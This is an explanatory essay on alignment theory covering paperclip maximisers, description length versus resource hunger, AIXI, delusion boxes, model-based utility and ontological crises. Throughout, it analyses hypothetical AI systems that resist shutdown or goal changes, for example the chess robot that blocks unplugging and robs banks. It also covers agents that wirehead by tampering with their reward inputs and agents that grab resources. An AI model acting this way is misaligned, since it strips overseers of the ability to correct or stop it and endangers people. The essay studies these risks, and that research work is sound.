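# Hungry Optimisers and Simple Utility Functions

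## Optimisers, utility functions and the argument about simple goals

AI alignment theory is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals people intend. One of its early and most repeated arguments concerns powerful systems with very simple goals. The standard example is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe. According to the argument, people could build such a machine, perhaps by accident, and its goal would give it a reason to gather ever more of the matter and energy that people need to live. The argument relies on the goal having a short description and on more resources always helping to achieve it. Writers on the subject often treat these two properties as one, though a goal can have either without the other.

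### Optimisers and expected utility

An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions or plans for those that score highest on some criterion. A route planner that compares roads by travel time is a simple example. In alignment theory the criterion is usually a utility function, which gives each outcome (or each history of events) a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on a discussion site where much of this theory first appeared, gives the function for the standard example. Utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that lasts ten seconds counts as much as ten clips that last one second each.

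Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so an optimiser ranks them by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that utility is the number of clips in existence at the end of the year, and that a machine has two plans. If it runs its one press all year, it makes 100 clips for certain. If it first spends time and wire on building a second press, it has a 70% chance of ending with 180 clips and a 30% chance of ending with 40. The expected utility of the second plan is 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 40 = 138, so the machine builds the press. It would choose the safe plan only if the second plan's chance of success fell below about 43%. The utility function contains no term for presses, so a press has value only through the clips it would make. Building the press is therefore an instrumental goal, and having more clips is the final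 goal.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, uses economics to explain why we might expect an advanced system to fit this picture. Under the expected utility theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, or else it is open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles until its fuel runs out and never improve its position by its own standards. Business rivals and natural selection remove only those inconsistencies that some competitor is currently exploiting. Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite its own design would have a reason to look for all its inconsistencies before anyone exploited them.

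Others put less weight on the theorem. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that an agent which expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and saves effort by not correcting them. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, distinguished two senses in which a system can have a utility function. Programmers may write the function into the machine, or an observer may use one to summarise preferences that the machine has in some other form. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings contain no separate utility function that an engineer could replace. Eric Drexler went further, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), and held that a collection of specialised research tools could reach superhuman ability without containing any agent that plans towards a goal. The argument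 about simple goals concerns systems that do plan, however common they turn out to be.

### How to measure the length of a goal

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it in a chosen programming language. Simple goals, also called "low-complexity values", are those whose utility functions have a short description length. This measures how briefly a goal can be stated, not how hard it is to reach. The rules of chess and the goal of winning fit on a page, though playing perfectly is far beyond any computer. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so a working program gives only an upper bound on the description length.

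The choice of language matters to a limited extent. Take two languages, U and V, and a goal g whose shortest program in V has length K_V(g). Anyone can run that program in U by putting in front of it an interpreter for V, written in U. It follows that

K_U(g) ≤ K_V(g) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every goal. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant. For long descriptions the constant hardly matters. If the interpreters take 5,000 bits, a goal of a million bits remains far longer than a goal of 300 bits in either language. For two goals of 300 and 900 bits, however, a change of language could reverse the order. In the extreme case somebody could design a language with a single symbol for "satisfy human values". The goal would then be one symbol long, and all of its complexity would sit in the interpreter.

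A program that prints the digits of pi fits in a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits. A utility function that rewards computing those digits also needs a counter and a definition of which physical events count as computing a digit.

The formula for paperclips is just as short, but most of the program's length goes into defining "paperclip", since the program has to pick out bent wire from a description of the whole world. A molecular shape is easier to specify. Seven bits are enough to name a chemical element, and ten bits for each of three coordinates give its position, so a pattern of 100 atoms takes about 3,700 bits, plus whatever the program needs to find atoms. That extra length depends on the system's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world and state its goal.

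Nobody has written a program for human values, so we have no length to compare with these. *Complexity of value*, an entry on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, claims that what people want from AI is complex in exactly this technical sense. If so, a program for human values would be far longer than one for either of the other two goals in any ordinary language. Whether the pi or the paperclip program is shorter may depend on the language.

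None of these lengths determines whether a goal is hungry or satiable. A goal is hungry if more resources always raise expected utility, even if only slightly. It is satiable if some finite amount of resources fulfils it completely, so that more adds nothing. "Compute as many digits of pi as possible" is short and hungry. "Compute the thousandth digit of pi" is about as short and, on its face, satiable. The goal of making as many copies as possible of a particular random string of a billion bits is long and hungry, because its description must contain the whole string and another copy can always be made.

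### Where the idea came from

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, raised this worry before the paperclip example appeared. He suggested that a program for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

Paperclips entered the discussion in March 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote in passing on the Extropians mailing list about a machine intelligence that did nothing but make them. That summer Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as it could. He suggested that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine through a design error. It would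 turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal.

It is unclear who thought of the example first, since Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it. An edit recorded in the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* changed the credit from conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

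Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the general argument that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, because advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. His usual illustration was a chess robot, which *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes in detail. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing someone from unplugging it has high expected utility, and if that person persists, so does stopping them permanently. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would also be useful. The robot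 would resist being made to play draughts as well, since it would then play less chess.

Omohundro called the robot's utility function "simple", but the robot becomes a killer because the function puts no negative weight on murder. A million-line utility function with the same omission would lead to the same behaviour, so his argument is far more about the demand for resources and survival than about description length.

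Simplicity plays a larger role in Bostrom's 2012 paper. His examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates the decimals of pi indefinitely, and one that maximises paperclips. He wrote that an AI with simple goals like these would be easier to create than one with human-like values and dispositions. In his conclusion he repeated the point about pi more cautiously, calling such an AI "probably technically easier" to build. The paper also gave the two halves of the argument their current names, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though they have good instrumental reasons to do so.

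The paperclip maximiser is now called the squiggle maximiser, an AI that tries to fill the universe with some small pattern that means nothing to people. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* says that many readers took the original story to be about an AI whose makers had told it to produce paperclips. That would be an outer alignment failure, in which the mistake lies in the instruction. Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people give the system some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them.

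The two readings differ on where a simple goal would come from. A goal that a programmer types in as a crude instruction is simple because the instruction was short, whereas a goal that emerges inside the machine will be simple only if something in the learning process favours simplicity. In 2018 Yudkowsky described the utility function he had in mind as one that looks randomly chosen to a human observer and happens to get the most utility per gram from tiny molecular shapes. In his account the shape is simple, but the function that ranks it highest need not be, so a world full of identical copies would not prove that the system behind them had a short utility function.

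### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A powerful optimiser can have a simple goal.
2. Simple goals are likely to arise in the powerful optimisers that people build.
3. Most simple goals are hungry.
4. A powerful system with a hungry goal that ignores people endangers them.

If all four hold, and if the goals in question do ignore people, then building powerful optimisers is likely to put people in danger.

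The orthogonality thesis belongs to premise 1. Bostrom holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He can therefore accept the objection a philosopher may raise that counting sand for ever is irrational, because a system could be irrational in that sense and still plan superbly. Everitt and colleagues draw the practical consequence that a highly intelligent system will not work out that making paperclips is pointless and turn to art or human happiness instead.

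Armstrong defended a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. No agent could act sensibly on a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to state or twenty years to check. The second exclusion does not apply to simple goals.

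The narrower thesis is almost trivial for a machine whose programmers wrote its utility function, because they could replace that function with any other. For other kinds of machine, Armstrong argued that anyone who denies the thesis, and so holds that no efficient system could pursue some goal G, must also hold that a human society would fail to build such a system even if it were strongly motivated and had a million years and huge resources.

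Bostrom noted that under the orthogonality thesis nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but that this doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Armstrong observed that a particular team will build the first such systems, using particular methods that will probably be aimed at a narrow region of the space of goals. Paperclip maximisers could therefore be possible even if no real method of building AI would ever produce one.

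Premise 2 is a claim about likelihood and needs evidence of its own. Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build begins to support it, but depends on human values needing a long description. GreaterWrong's entry on complexity of value treats the claim that human values are complex as separate from orthogonality. If a machine that served human values were scarcely more complex than one that maximised diamonds, a benevolent system might not be especially hard to build, even if paperclip maximisers are possible. Goals that are easier to build also may not be more likely, because developers choose goals for usefulness as well as convenience.

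Premise 3 relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that a few means, such as gaining resources, serve a wide range of final goals. Bostrom claimed only that such means would raise the chances of success for many goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The word "most" in the premise makes a stronger claim, which requires a way of counting goals. Because there are infinitely many possible programs, no probability distribution can give them all equal weight. One natural choice is a simplicity-weighted distribution, which gives shorter descriptions more weight, and later formal work on instrumental convergence has tried several others. The distribution has to match the process in premise 2, because training could regularly produce exceptions even if most simple goals were hungry under some other distribution.

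Premise 4 does not mention simplicity. It requires only that an optimiser be powerful, be hungry and disregard people, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine shows. The machine might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but it would stop at once if it expected more digits from a world without people and had the power to bring that world about. The length of the utility function matters only indirectly, because a short function has little room to list the things people care about. A short goal could still refer to people's wishes without listing them, and the entry on complexity of value allows for this, since it denies only that a simple, "non-meta" solution exists.

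The case for danger can therefore hold even if its claims about simplicity are wrong. Someone who rejects premise 2 and expects training to give AI systems long, complicated goals still has to ask whether those goals are hungry and whether they leave people out.

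## Whether a simple utility function can steer a system in the physical world

Premise 1 holds that a powerful optimiser can have a simple goal. In a loose sense, this is true of any system, because some utility function fits any behaviour. The premise supports a warning about danger only if a utility function with a short description helps select the system's actions and refers to something outside the machine. Both conditions concern short descriptions, and the demand for resources is relevant only in places.

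### Utility functions that describe without steering

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave a recipe that makes any system a perfect utility maximiser. It starts from the system's policy, the complete rule that fixes its action after every possible history. For a history h and an action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

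Over a fixed number of steps, the policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less. This method works equally well for a stone and a chess champion.

Shah's example is a robot that always twitches. An engineer could build one by wiring a random number generator to its motors. The robot perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever twitches it makes and 0 to anything else. We can't use this function to predict what the robot will do, because we have to watch the robot before we can write the function down. A second robot might choose its actions to twitch as often as possible over the next century. The two would look alike until someone tried to unplug them. The first would keep twitching until it lost power, while the second would have a reason to block the person's hand and find a spare battery. Shah accepts that the second kind of robot would be dangerous.

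Even the recipe's own function would change the robot's behaviour if the robot planned with it. Suppose someone will pull the plug in ten steps. The robot scores 10 if it twitches throughout, but it would score 109 if it could spend one step guarding the plug and so gain another 100 steps. A machine that chose its actions by calculating U would guard the plug, which the twitching robot does not do. To fit the twitching robot in a world like this, the function has to give 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy.

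Omohundro's appeal to the expected utility theorem therefore doesn't establish that advanced systems will have goals in the sense that premise 1 needs. Grace (2021) set out the reasoning before arguing against it: some behaviour poses no dire risk to humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour cannot imply such a risk. Shah disputed only the step from intelligence to goals and set aside the separate claim that people are especially likely to build goal-directed systems.

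Description length does not distinguish the two robots either. Shah's function runs the policy it comes from and compares the result with the action taken, so it is only a few lines longer than that policy. The twitching robot's utility function therefore steers nothing but is still very short, perhaps shorter than one that counts paperclips.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, proposes a test that separates them. A system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the first robot. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each movement and picks the one with the highest utility would be far longer and no more accurate. For a chess engine, the shortest program may instead be one that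 works out which moves would win. The programs' lengths depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant.

The same piece offers a looser version, in which a system is goal-directed for a given person if treating it as having goals is that person's best way to predict it. Shah objected that this is too broad. Many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by supposing that it has aims, and they need not worry that it will take over the world. The objection is weaker against the shortest-program version, since an engineer's account of the laptop doesn't depend on what its owner knows. But finding the shortest program for a complicated machine is infeasible in practice, so although the test clarifies what a goal is, we can't use it to identify which machines have one.

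The twitching robot example doesn't settle whether someone could build a system that a short function actually steers. The builder would write the function into the rule the system uses to choose its actions.

### AIXI and the delusion box

The purest design of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that each observation it receives comes with a number, the reward, and it acts to make the total reward as high as possible. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave its rule in a form that reduces to three lines:

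next action = the a with the highest V(ha)

V(ha) = Σ_o ξ(o | ha) · V(hao)

V(h) = r(h) + max_a V(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, ha is that history followed by action a, and hao adds the observation o that follows. The reward in the latest observation is r(h), a number between 0 and 1. In the third line, the value of a history is its latest reward plus the value of the best next action. In the second, the value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The agent looks ahead a fixed number of steps and ignores any later rewards.

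AIXI computes the probabilities ξ by considering every program that could be generating its observations and discarding those inconsistent with the history. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose that only two programs remain, of 10 and 12 bits, and that there is one step left. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 0.5 for action A and 0.9 for action B, and the longer one predicts 1 for A and 0 for B, then A is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and B is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, so AIXI chooses B.

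No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never halt. But AIXI does show mathematically that a very short utility function can direct an agent with almost unlimited powers of prediction. The function is the sum of the agent's rewards and contains nothing about paperclips or diamonds. A trainer who wanted diamonds would have to build a device that detects them and sends a reward for each one, and the agent's goal would still be to maximise its total reward rather than the number of diamonds.

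Ring and Orseau asked what such an agent would do if it could control its own observations. They modelled this with a "delusion box", a mechanism that can alter observations before the agent receives them. Each action combines a movement in the world with a program for the box to run. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but a reinforcement learning agent can program it to report a reward of 1 for ever.

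They gave a bound on when it will do so. Let P be the agent's probability that a working box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes full reward in any world that lacks a box. The first quantity exceeds the second once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

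An agent that averages 0.5 from ordinary work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box is real. An agent that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to become as sure as necessary. They called their reasoning "arguments" because they had not proved every step.

An agent whose goal is some event, such as reaching a certain place, does no better if the programmers define the event by what the agent observes. In one version, utility halves with every step of delay. If real work would take 12 steps and a box could fake the right observations in 4, the agent will use the box if it assigns a probability above 2^−8, or about 0.4%, to the box existing. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations will make the box produce something monotonous. Only the fourth agent, which seeks observations that rule out as many explanations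 of its world as possible, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. The other three fail because their utility depends on their observations and would be just as high if the world behind those observations were different. The brevity of their utility functions is not the cause, since the fourth agent's is about as short.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. *Delusion Box*, an entry on GreaterWrong, credits Yudkowsky with an earlier version of the argument, in which AIXI finds ways to control its reward channel and so stops doing what its trainers used the channel to teach.

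A wireheading agent may not be harmless, even though it no longer pursues its task. Ring and Orseau considered what happens when the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and earns no reward. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so its best policy is identical to that of an agent whose only task is to survive. The argument about short descriptions therefore also bears on the demand for resources, because protecting a machine can take resources even when the machine produces nothing.

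An agent that uses a delusion box to hold its reward at 1 is pursuing a very simple goal, so the delusion box does not show that simple goals are impossible. Trainers have difficulty when they use that goal as a proxy for another, such as making diamonds.

### Utility computed over a model of the world

People can usually tell the difference between a film and an event. Bill Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, took this as a clue to a better design. He described being confident that his dogs were resting in the kitchen, though he could neither see nor hear them. He cared about the dogs as represented in his mental model of the house, and he would avoid anything that made the model less accurate. A film on television changed what he saw but did not affect his beliefs about the dogs.

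Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It first finds the program q that best explains its history, by balancing how well q predicts the observations against how short q is. It then computes utility from the internal states of that program:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q gives the utility if z is what happened. The agent averages this utility over the possible histories, weighting each by its probability given the agent's observations.

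His first example is a world of three hidden switches, s, r and v. The agent observes s and v, and it earns 1 at each step where its action matches r, which it cannot see. Switch r always takes the value s had one step earlier. The agent also has a delusion box that can overwrite both readings. If it keeps observing s, it always knows r and earns 1. If it overwrites the readings, it has to infer s from older observations, and a random flip breaks the pattern with probability 1% at each step. Its next guess is right 99% of the time, and its accuracy then falls towards 50% as the flips accumulate. The agent can predict this loss, so it does not use the box.

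The example answers the problem posed by the delusion box because a short utility function steers the agent towards a fact about its world that it never observes. Hibbard acknowledged that he had argued from examples and had not proved the result for a broad class of agents. He also noted an exception for worlds with no randomness, where an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations and so loses nothing by blinding itself.

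Basing utility on the state of the world is also not enough. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the state can include the tampering. A complete description of a room contains both the air temperature and the thermometer reading. A utility function based on the reading is therefore a function of the room's state, yet an agent could still maximise it by holding a match under the thermometer. Hibbard told the paper's authors privately that his functions differ in spirit from the kind they analysed. In practice, both positions require the function to refer to the right part of the model.

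To write a utility function for the physical world, the designer has to know something about that world in advance. A designer working on chess knows everything relevant and can write the function directly in terms of the board, but in the physical world the designer knows only some things and the agent has to learn the rest. Hibbard's solution was to write the utility function as a specification that the agent matches to structures in its model once it has learned one. His example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might contain Smith's name, his address, photographs and recordings, and the agent has to find him and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching would exist and did not describe them.

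The matching can also produce a wrong result instead of no result. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. His goal was clear, but he had a wrong model. The note treats such mistakes as serious failures that are much simpler than wireheading.

### Diamonds in a new physics

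An agent may replace its model of the world with a better one, which creates a problem for any goal stated in the old model's terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new ontology may not include atoms as basic objects. The utility function then has nothing to apply to, and the agent cannot rank its plans until it resolves the crisis.

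AIXI never faces this crisis, because its reward arrives through the same channel whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory, since builders care about changes in the world and reward is only a proxy for those changes. A simple goal about observations still applies when the agent's theory changes, but it gives the agent a reason to tamper with its inputs. Defining the goal in terms of the world removes that reason, but the agent then has to translate the goal whenever its theory changes.

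De Blanc's method translates a utility function using a map φ from each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state is the expected value of U under that distribution. The method searches for φ together with a map in the opposite direction, choosing the pair that lets each model best reproduce the other's sensor readings and the way its states change after each action.

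He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each new end to the corresponding old end, and the new second and fourth positions to the old second and third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

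The same map works less well for a slightly different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the map would give 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one. The goal had been all or nothing, but it would now have an intermediate value that nobody chose.

Alignment theorists use the diamond maximiser as a test case because diamond seems to have a precise physical definition, as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers give the machine an ontology in which the world is a list of atoms, each with an element, a position and a set of bonds. The utility function counts the carbon atoms whose four bonds all lead to carbon. This function fits on a page, but it is slightly wrong, because a molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has one carbon atom bonded to four others and would score 1. With a fixed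 supply of carbon, the machine would still score higher by making diamond, because nearly every atom inside a large diamond counts, compared with one carbon atom in five in neopentane.

The machine then learns that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. "Carbon" no longer names a basic object, so the translation has to find something in the new model that behaves as carbon did in the old one. Nuclei with six protons do so almost perfectly. Carbon-14 is awkward because it has six protons but eventually decays into nitrogen, and atoms in the old model never changed element. A translation that matches behaviour would probably still count it as carbon, because it acts like carbon over most periods.

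Quantum mechanics causes more trouble because the electrons in a crystal are spread over many atoms, and no separate object in the theory corresponds to the line between two atoms in the old model. Being bonded becomes a matter of degree. One translation might give each carbon atom a score between 0 and 1 for how fully its four bonds have formed. Another, which agrees with the first on ordinary diamond, might give 1 to any atom above the halfway mark and 0 to the rest.

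A maximiser, however, will also consider arrangements that are not ordinary diamond. Suppose that a given amount of energy could produce either 100 fully bonded atoms or 150 atoms in a strained form with a bonding score of 0.6. Ordinary diamond scores 100 points under either translation. The strained form scores 150 × 0.6 = 90 points under the graded translation, so the machine makes diamond, but it scores 150 under the translation with a cut-off, so the machine makes the strained form instead. The programmers' original code does not settle which translation is right, because the question could not arise in their ontology.

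De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it was impractical for large models. If the new model were a toy world of 100 sites, each either empty or holding one of two kinds of atom, it would have 3^100 possible states, or about 5 × 10^47, and the map would need a separate entry for each. He suggested that programmers could state a goal in one ontology they understood and have the machine translate it into all its other candidate ontologies before anyone switched it on. The translation would then happen earlier, but it would still require a rule.

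None of this makes a diamond maximiser impossible. De Blanc pointed out that people go through ontological crises too, and chemists kept the concept of diamond when they moved from classical atoms to quantum mechanics. The difficulty is making sure that a *particular* simple goal survives. A machine that resolves its crisis badly still has a goal, and it may pursue half-bonded carbon as hard as it would have pursued diamond.

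### How much of the goal is in the model

The page of code for diamonds is short because the list of atoms does most of the work. If M is the machine's model of the world and U its utility function, then

K(U) ≤ K(M) + K(U | M) + c,

where K(M) is the description length of the model, K(U | M) is the length of the shortest program for U that may call on the model, and c is a small constant. For diamonds K(U | M) might be a few hundred bits, while the model that finds carbon atoms in the output of cameras and spectrometers might take millions. The inequality gives only an upper limit, since the goal doesn't need the parts of the model that deal with street maps or grammar. Still, someone who had to state the goal in terms of raw sensor data would have to include a good deal of the rest.

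This affects premise 1 less than it might seem. A machine that can build diamond factories needs a model of chemistry whatever its goal is, so a simple goal adds only the few hundred bits to a very large system. But those bits refer to particular parts of the model, and they may refer to nothing once the machine replaces it. Ontological crises are therefore a problem for goals that are short only because they rely on the model.

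A model that has learned a great deal about people contains concepts such as health and consent, so a goal that refers to them is also shorter when it can use the model. The difference in length between a goal about diamonds and one about human values may therefore be smaller inside a well-informed machine than it looks from outside.

### Whether a single goal would make a system less capable

AIXI and Hibbard's agent are textbook devices, and a critic may doubt that we can learn much from them about machines that people could build. As Armstrong observed, neural networks have no separate utility function that an engineer could replace. Ring and Orseau defended studying uncomputable agents because only they are guaranteed to find the best strategy, and this guarantee helps in working out the theoretical limits of computable agents. Some real programs also resemble the textbook agents. A chess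 engine, for example, has a fixed objective and searches for moves that serve it. Under the test based on the shortest predictive program, a system with no explicit objective can still have a goal, present in how it behaves as a whole. The criticism counts against assuming that advanced AI in general will look like AIXI, but not against the possibility that some advanced system will have a simple goal.

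Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, made the more ambitious objection that a system with one overriding goal would be bad at pursuing it. Armstrong had excluded from the orthogonality thesis goals so complex that they cripple the agent. Heylighen in effect argues that a goal can also cripple an agent by being too simple.

Heylighen's argument begins with the number of possible plans. A chess player with about 30 moves to choose from on each of 60 turns faces some 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 different 500-word answers. No computer could score every option, so an intelligent system needs some way to ignore almost all of them. He calls this the frame problem. Animals solve it with many partly independent values, such as pain, taste, fear and curiosity, which direct attention to what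 matters and limit one another. Language models, on his account, solve it by learning from human text which next steps are plausible, and they absorb human values in the process.

An engineer who imposed a single utility function would override these filters. Heylighen expects the system to become less flexible, exploit loopholes in its measure of success, and ignore lines of thought not directly related to that measure, including some that would have helped. He also expects the explosion of possibilities to return. A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, lightning, software bugs and every living person, then the ways of dealing with each, and then how those solutions might interfere with one another.

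Much of this is persuasive against a machine that tries to score every possible plan, as AIXI does, but less persuasive against one that searches selectively. Chess programs play better than any human with winning as their only objective, and they examine a tiny fraction of the possible sequences because they have good rules for judging which positions are worth exploring. Such rules can therefore serve a single final goal. Heylighen replies that they depend on the domain and do not transfer easily to the open world, where the possibilities are unlimited. But he also says that language models can judge what is relevant across a huge range of tasks. An engineer could use a language model to propose steps and a separate program to rank them by the number of paperclips they would produce.

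Heylighen would presumably answer that the proposals would already reflect human values. He argues that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. The ranking program could then choose only among decent options. This protection would weaken if the engineer later trained the proposing model on the paperclip count, or if steps that each looked ordinary added up to something harmful. Experiments would be needed to find out how far it holds, and Heylighen's case rests on general reasoning about search and evolution.

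The example of the obstacles sets too high a standard, because an expected utility maximiser has no reason to list every conceivable threat. It would deal with those likely or serious enough to justify the effort, as a factory manager insures against fire and ignores meteorites. Heylighen is right that no physical system could find the best possible plan, but a system could fall far short of that and still plan much better than the people around it.

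Two of his warnings are also in some tension. He expects strict maximisation to produce "nightmare scenarios" in which the system finds shortcuts its makers never thought of, yet he also expects it to make the system unintelligent. Both could be true of one machine, since an agent can be ingenious at maximising a narrow measure and helpless at other tasks. But the first warning still implies that a system with a single goal can be resourceful in pursuing it.

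Suppose Heylighen is right that having a single simple goal handicaps a system, but the handicap is moderate. Systems with many values would then outperform systems with one, so developers who wanted useful products would have a reason to build systems with many. Simple goals would then be rarer among the powerful systems people build, which counts against premise 2. Premise 1 would fail only if the handicap were so large that no system with a single simple goal could become powerful. The success of programs whose only goal is to win at chess shows that the handicap is not that large in every domain.

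## What makes a goal demand unlimited resources

Two features of a goal determine its demand for resources. One is the shape of its utility function, meaning how utility changes as resources grow, and the other is its scope, the region of space, time or action that the goal concerns. Premise 3 links hunger to simplicity, claiming that most simple goals are hungry. But a programmer can often make a hungry goal satiable, or a satiable one hungry, by changing a few characters of its utility function, so demand can vary enormously while description length stays almost constant.

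### The shape of a utility function

Let r be the amount of resources an agent holds, in some convenient unit, and suppose that the agent can turn them into whatever its goal rewards. Here are three utility functions that each fit on one line:

u = r

u = 1 − exp(−r)

u = min(r, k)

With u = r, each unit of resources adds the same amount of utility. The standard paperclip function is also linear in resources if each unit of matter and energy yields the same number of clips.

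With u = 1 − exp(−r), each unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. One unit gives 0.632, two give 0.865 and ten give 0.99995. Utility is bounded because it approaches 1 without reaching it, but the goal is still hungry because another unit always adds something. An agent with ten units could gain at most about 0.000045 more from the rest of the universe.

With u = min(r, k), utility rises steadily until the agent holds k units and then stops. The goal is satiable, though k may be very large. If k is 10^20 and the agent can never gather that much, it behaves exactly like an agent with u = r.

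Adding such a cap to a goal costs very little length. If g is a utility function and k is the level at which it should stop rising, then

K(min(g, k)) ≤ K(g) + K(k) + c,

where K is description length and c is a small constant. Written in binary, 10^20 takes 67 digits. The pattern of 100 atoms described earlier took about 3,700 bits, so a cap of this size would make its description only slightly longer.

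The two properties can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Hungry | Satiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Make as much diamond as possible | Make one gram of diamond |
| **Complex** | Print as many copies as possible of a particular encyclopaedia | Print one copy of that encyclopaedia |

The encyclopaedia's text makes the goals in the bottom row complex, like the billion-bit string described earlier. In both rows, the hungry goal and the satiable one differ by a few words. The right-hand column classifies the goals only by what they reward, although an agent might gather more resources to become more certain that it had succeeded.

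### Taking more and risking what one has

A hungry goal gives an agent a reason to take more resources when they are free and safe. It does not follow that the agent would risk what it already has. Suppose an agent safely holds 10 units and may gamble them. It will have 10^20 units if the gamble succeeds, which happens with probability p, and nothing if it fails. All the functions considered here give a utility of 0 for no resources, so the agent gambles if

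p × u(10^20) > u(10), or p > u(10) / u(10^20).

The table gives this threshold for several functions, including the natural logarithm, which has no ceiling but rises more and more slowly.

| Utility function | Is more always better? | Success probability above which the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| u = r | Yes | 10^−19 |
| u = ln(1 + r) | Yes | About 0.05 |
| u = 1 − exp(−r) | Yes | About 0.99995 |
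| u = min(r, 20) | No | 0.5 |
| u = min(r, 10) | No | It never gambles |

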